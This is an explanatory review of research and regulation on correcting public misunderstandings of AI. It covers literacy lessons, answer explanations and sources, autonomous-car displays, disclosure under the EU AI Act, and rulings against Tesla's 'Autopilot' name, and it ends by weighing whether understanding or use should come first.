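Teachers, companies and governments have tried to correct misunderstandings of AI by explaining how it works, giving reasons for its answers, changing its wording and restricting the names companies may give it. These measures can change what people believe without changing what they do. For example, a student may learn how chatbots produce text and still copy a chatbot's wrong answers.

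### Teaching people how AI works

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts text, described its limitations and gave tips for using it. The others read only a short general introduction. Everyone then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to accept each one.

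| What students read | Accepted correct solutions | Accepted wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Text on how ChatGPT works | 63% | 49% |
| General introduction | 81% | 56% |

The difference for wrong solutions was small enough to be due to chance, but the drop for correct ones was not. The text seems to have made students warier of ChatGPT in general without helping them spot its mistakes. They spent only about four minutes reading it, and a trial this small could easily miss a useful effect.

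Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce reliance on wrong advice. One text warned that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, so readers could tell when to doubt it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly recommends simple reports on how a model is likely to behave, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users.

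Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) describe a two-hour workshop they held for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how chatbots work and fail, and practised checking answers and improving their questions. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these left out important information.

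Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete suggestions, compared with 67% for other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers were modestly better. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI did not reliably predict how they behaved, which is a reason not to judge such a course by questionnaire.

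*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which people take the role of a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the answer that would score higher. Some of the 274 US participants played the game, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, give money for no particular cause, or choose a certain hotel.

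Players had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot, a result that was only just statistically significant. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the difference. The game also included examples of manipulation, which may have helped more than the lesson on training did. The charity was real, so resisting the chatbot was not necessarily an improvement.

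The review *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) concludes that AI literacy recalibrates trust instead of increasing it. The Estonian trial shows why researchers need to check this, because students who trust a chatbot less may simply reject more of its good answers. The review also describes novices as inclined to reject AI, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that people who score low on AI literacy tests are often more willing to use it.

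### Explanations attached to an answer

A company can also give reasons for each answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 US adults. The AI was Theta, the fictitious system that Chen and colleagues later used with their videos. Participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. Theta got half of the questions wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

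| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

The last column averages the results for Theta's right and wrong answers. Someone who always agreed with Theta would have scored 50%. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why participants often found the wrong answers more convincing.

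Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Explanations were less persuasive when they contradicted themselves, and people then agreed with 70% of the wrong answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

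Showing more of a system's reasoning can make its errors harder to catch. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI made one assessment from photographs and another from the car's specifications, then combined them. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the two assessments, a written explanation, or both.

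Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70% to 75%, but they did not help people reject wrong advice. Showing people the separate opinions also led them to follow more correct advice, but they rejected only 36% of wrong advice, compared with 42% when the opinions were hidden. This difference in rejection came from cases where the two opinions agreed, in which people who could see the agreement rejected 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who could not.

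Participants had no good reason to be reassured when the AI's two opinions agreed, because both came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its opinions agreed. Participants may have thought the opinions were independent. When the opinions conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference to their decisions.

Participants' accuracy rose from 62% with the combined advice alone to 67% with both additions, because they followed the AI more often. Always following it would have given them 75%. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the additions described how the AI had reached its advice but gave people nothing to check about the car itself. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

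### What a car shows the people inside it

Some cars have a screen that shows the vehicles and pedestrians their software has detected. A passenger can check this information by looking out of the window. If a cyclist beside the car is missing from the screen, she learns something useful about the software's limits. But a pedestrian on the screen shows only that the software has detected someone, and she may wrongly conclude that it knows what that person will do next. A driver who has to supervise the car could also watch the screen instead of the road.

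A car can also display an estimate of how likely it is to be able to keep driving itself. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested such a display in a driving simulator. Drivers with the display trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road, yet they took over faster when they needed to. A study that measured only trust or only attention would have missed this benefit. The display can help only if the estimate drops when the software is likely to fail. If the software misclassifies a person in a bulky costume but calculates a high confidence score, the driver will see high confidence just before the mistake.

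### Less human-like wording

Freire and colleagues argue for describing the specific capacities an AI system has demonstrated, because human-like language influences how people understand the system and what roles they let it take. Of the studies here, Chen and colleagues' videos come closest to testing how news reports might do this. Only the companion video changed how much mind people saw in language models, so journalists who avoid calling chatbots companions may prevent some new misunderstandings without correcting those readers already have.

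The machine video made people warier of self-contradictory answers, but half of those answers were right, so the extra caution was unlikely to make people more accurate. That caution might be more useful outside the laboratory if chatbots contradict themselves mainly when they are wrong.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to rely on a chatbot's wrong answers when those answers included an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing. But expressions of doubt can also make a chatbot seem more conscious, so removing them to make it sound less human might lead people to rely on more of its mistakes.

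Human-like qualities do not always increase reliance either. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI presented as having values. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), making a chatbot warmer did not significantly change how much people trusted it. Making AI sound less human may give people a more accurate picture of it, but these results suggest it is not a dependable way to reduce reliance.

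### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Telling people this corrects the belief that a human is typing the replies, but not the much more common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

Labelling text as AI-generated can also lower trust in good information. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people generally trusted text from a language model more than text written by humans, but they trusted either kind less when it was labelled as coming from AI. The drop was modest, and the label didn't indicate whether the text was accurate. The best argument for disclosure may be that people are entitled to know whether they are dealing with AI, even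 if knowing doesn't improve their decisions.

Disclosure matters more when people don't realise software is involved, as with the job applicant who assumes a manager read her application. The AI Act will require organisations that use a "high-risk" system to help make decisions about people to tell those people about it. Many recruitment systems fall into this category. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed it to December 2027.

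The Act also includes a duty on AI literacy, which took effect in February 2025. It originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff and others operating AI on their behalf understood it well enough. Even before the EU amended the Act in 2026, the duty did not extend to customers. A bank might have had to train the employees who use its credit-scoring software, but not loan applicants.

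### Changing the name on the car

Regulators can also object to a product's name. Tesla advertised its partial automation as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and its website described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that these names were misleading and broke state law. A judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

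The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla sued the department to overturn the ruling, which it considers baseless.

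Tesla went further in October 2026, when it began using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026). The change came after Germany had called the old name misleading (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

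Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, so it can restrict those terms for every manufacturer before any company has misled its customers. The Act also makes it an offence to market any other vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself.

A US federal appeals court ruled that buyers who say Tesla misled them could not bring a class action, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). Researchers face a similar difficulty, because drivers get their ideas about a car from friends, videos and their own experience as well as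 from its name.

These legal decisions concern what a company may say, and they don't show whether drivers pay more attention afterwards. A name seems to influence the general public more than regular users, so a new name may help new buyers more than owners with established habits. Researchers could test this by recording how often European Tesla drivers look away from the road before and after they learn the new name.

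### Should understanding or use come first?

The case for putting understanding first is that people can't sensibly decide when to rely on a system if they are wrong about what it can do. They may follow a chatbot's bad medical advice or stop watching the road while using driver assistance. Better understanding could also protect them from companies that profit from their mistakes. On this view, people who use AI less once they understand it were previously using it for bad reasons.

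Someone who prioritizes use can reply that a system may help people even if their reasons for using it are bad. If a chatbot gives better advice than they would otherwise get, a lesson that discourages them from using it could do harm. The Estonian students, who rejected correct solutions more often after reading about ChatGPT, show how this might happen.

Suppose 100 people each have a symptom and must decide whether to see a doctor. In this invented example, people who decide alone are right 50% of the time, and those who use a chatbot 70%.

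| | Use the chatbot | Users who decide correctly | Others who decide correctly | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a lesson on AI | 80 | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 66 |
| After the lesson | 60 | 45 (75%) | 20 (50%) | 65 |

The lesson makes users better at judging the chatbot's advice, but it also discourages 20 people from using the chatbot, and the total falls slightly. In a trial that required everyone to use the chatbot, the lesson would look like a success. But if the chatbot's advice were worse than people's own judgment, discouraging them from using it would be a benefit.

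A friendly, human-like voice such as Iris's may calm a nervous passenger without making the car drive any better. This could be worthwhile in a robotaxi that is safer than a human driver, because the passenger has no driving to do and might otherwise choose a more dangerous way to travel. In a partially automated car, the same calm could make a driver slower to notice when the car makes a mistake.

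To decide between these priorities, a study should measure how good people's decisions are and include everyone who was offered the system, even those who refused it. It should record separately what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong. It should also weigh errors by their consequences, since missing a heart attack is much worse than making an unnecessary appointment. For partially automated cars, the equivalent measures are whether drivers take over in time and how many people are injured. Researchers would need to follow people for months, because the trials of teaching tested participants at most two days later, and people may forget a lesson long before they stop using the system.
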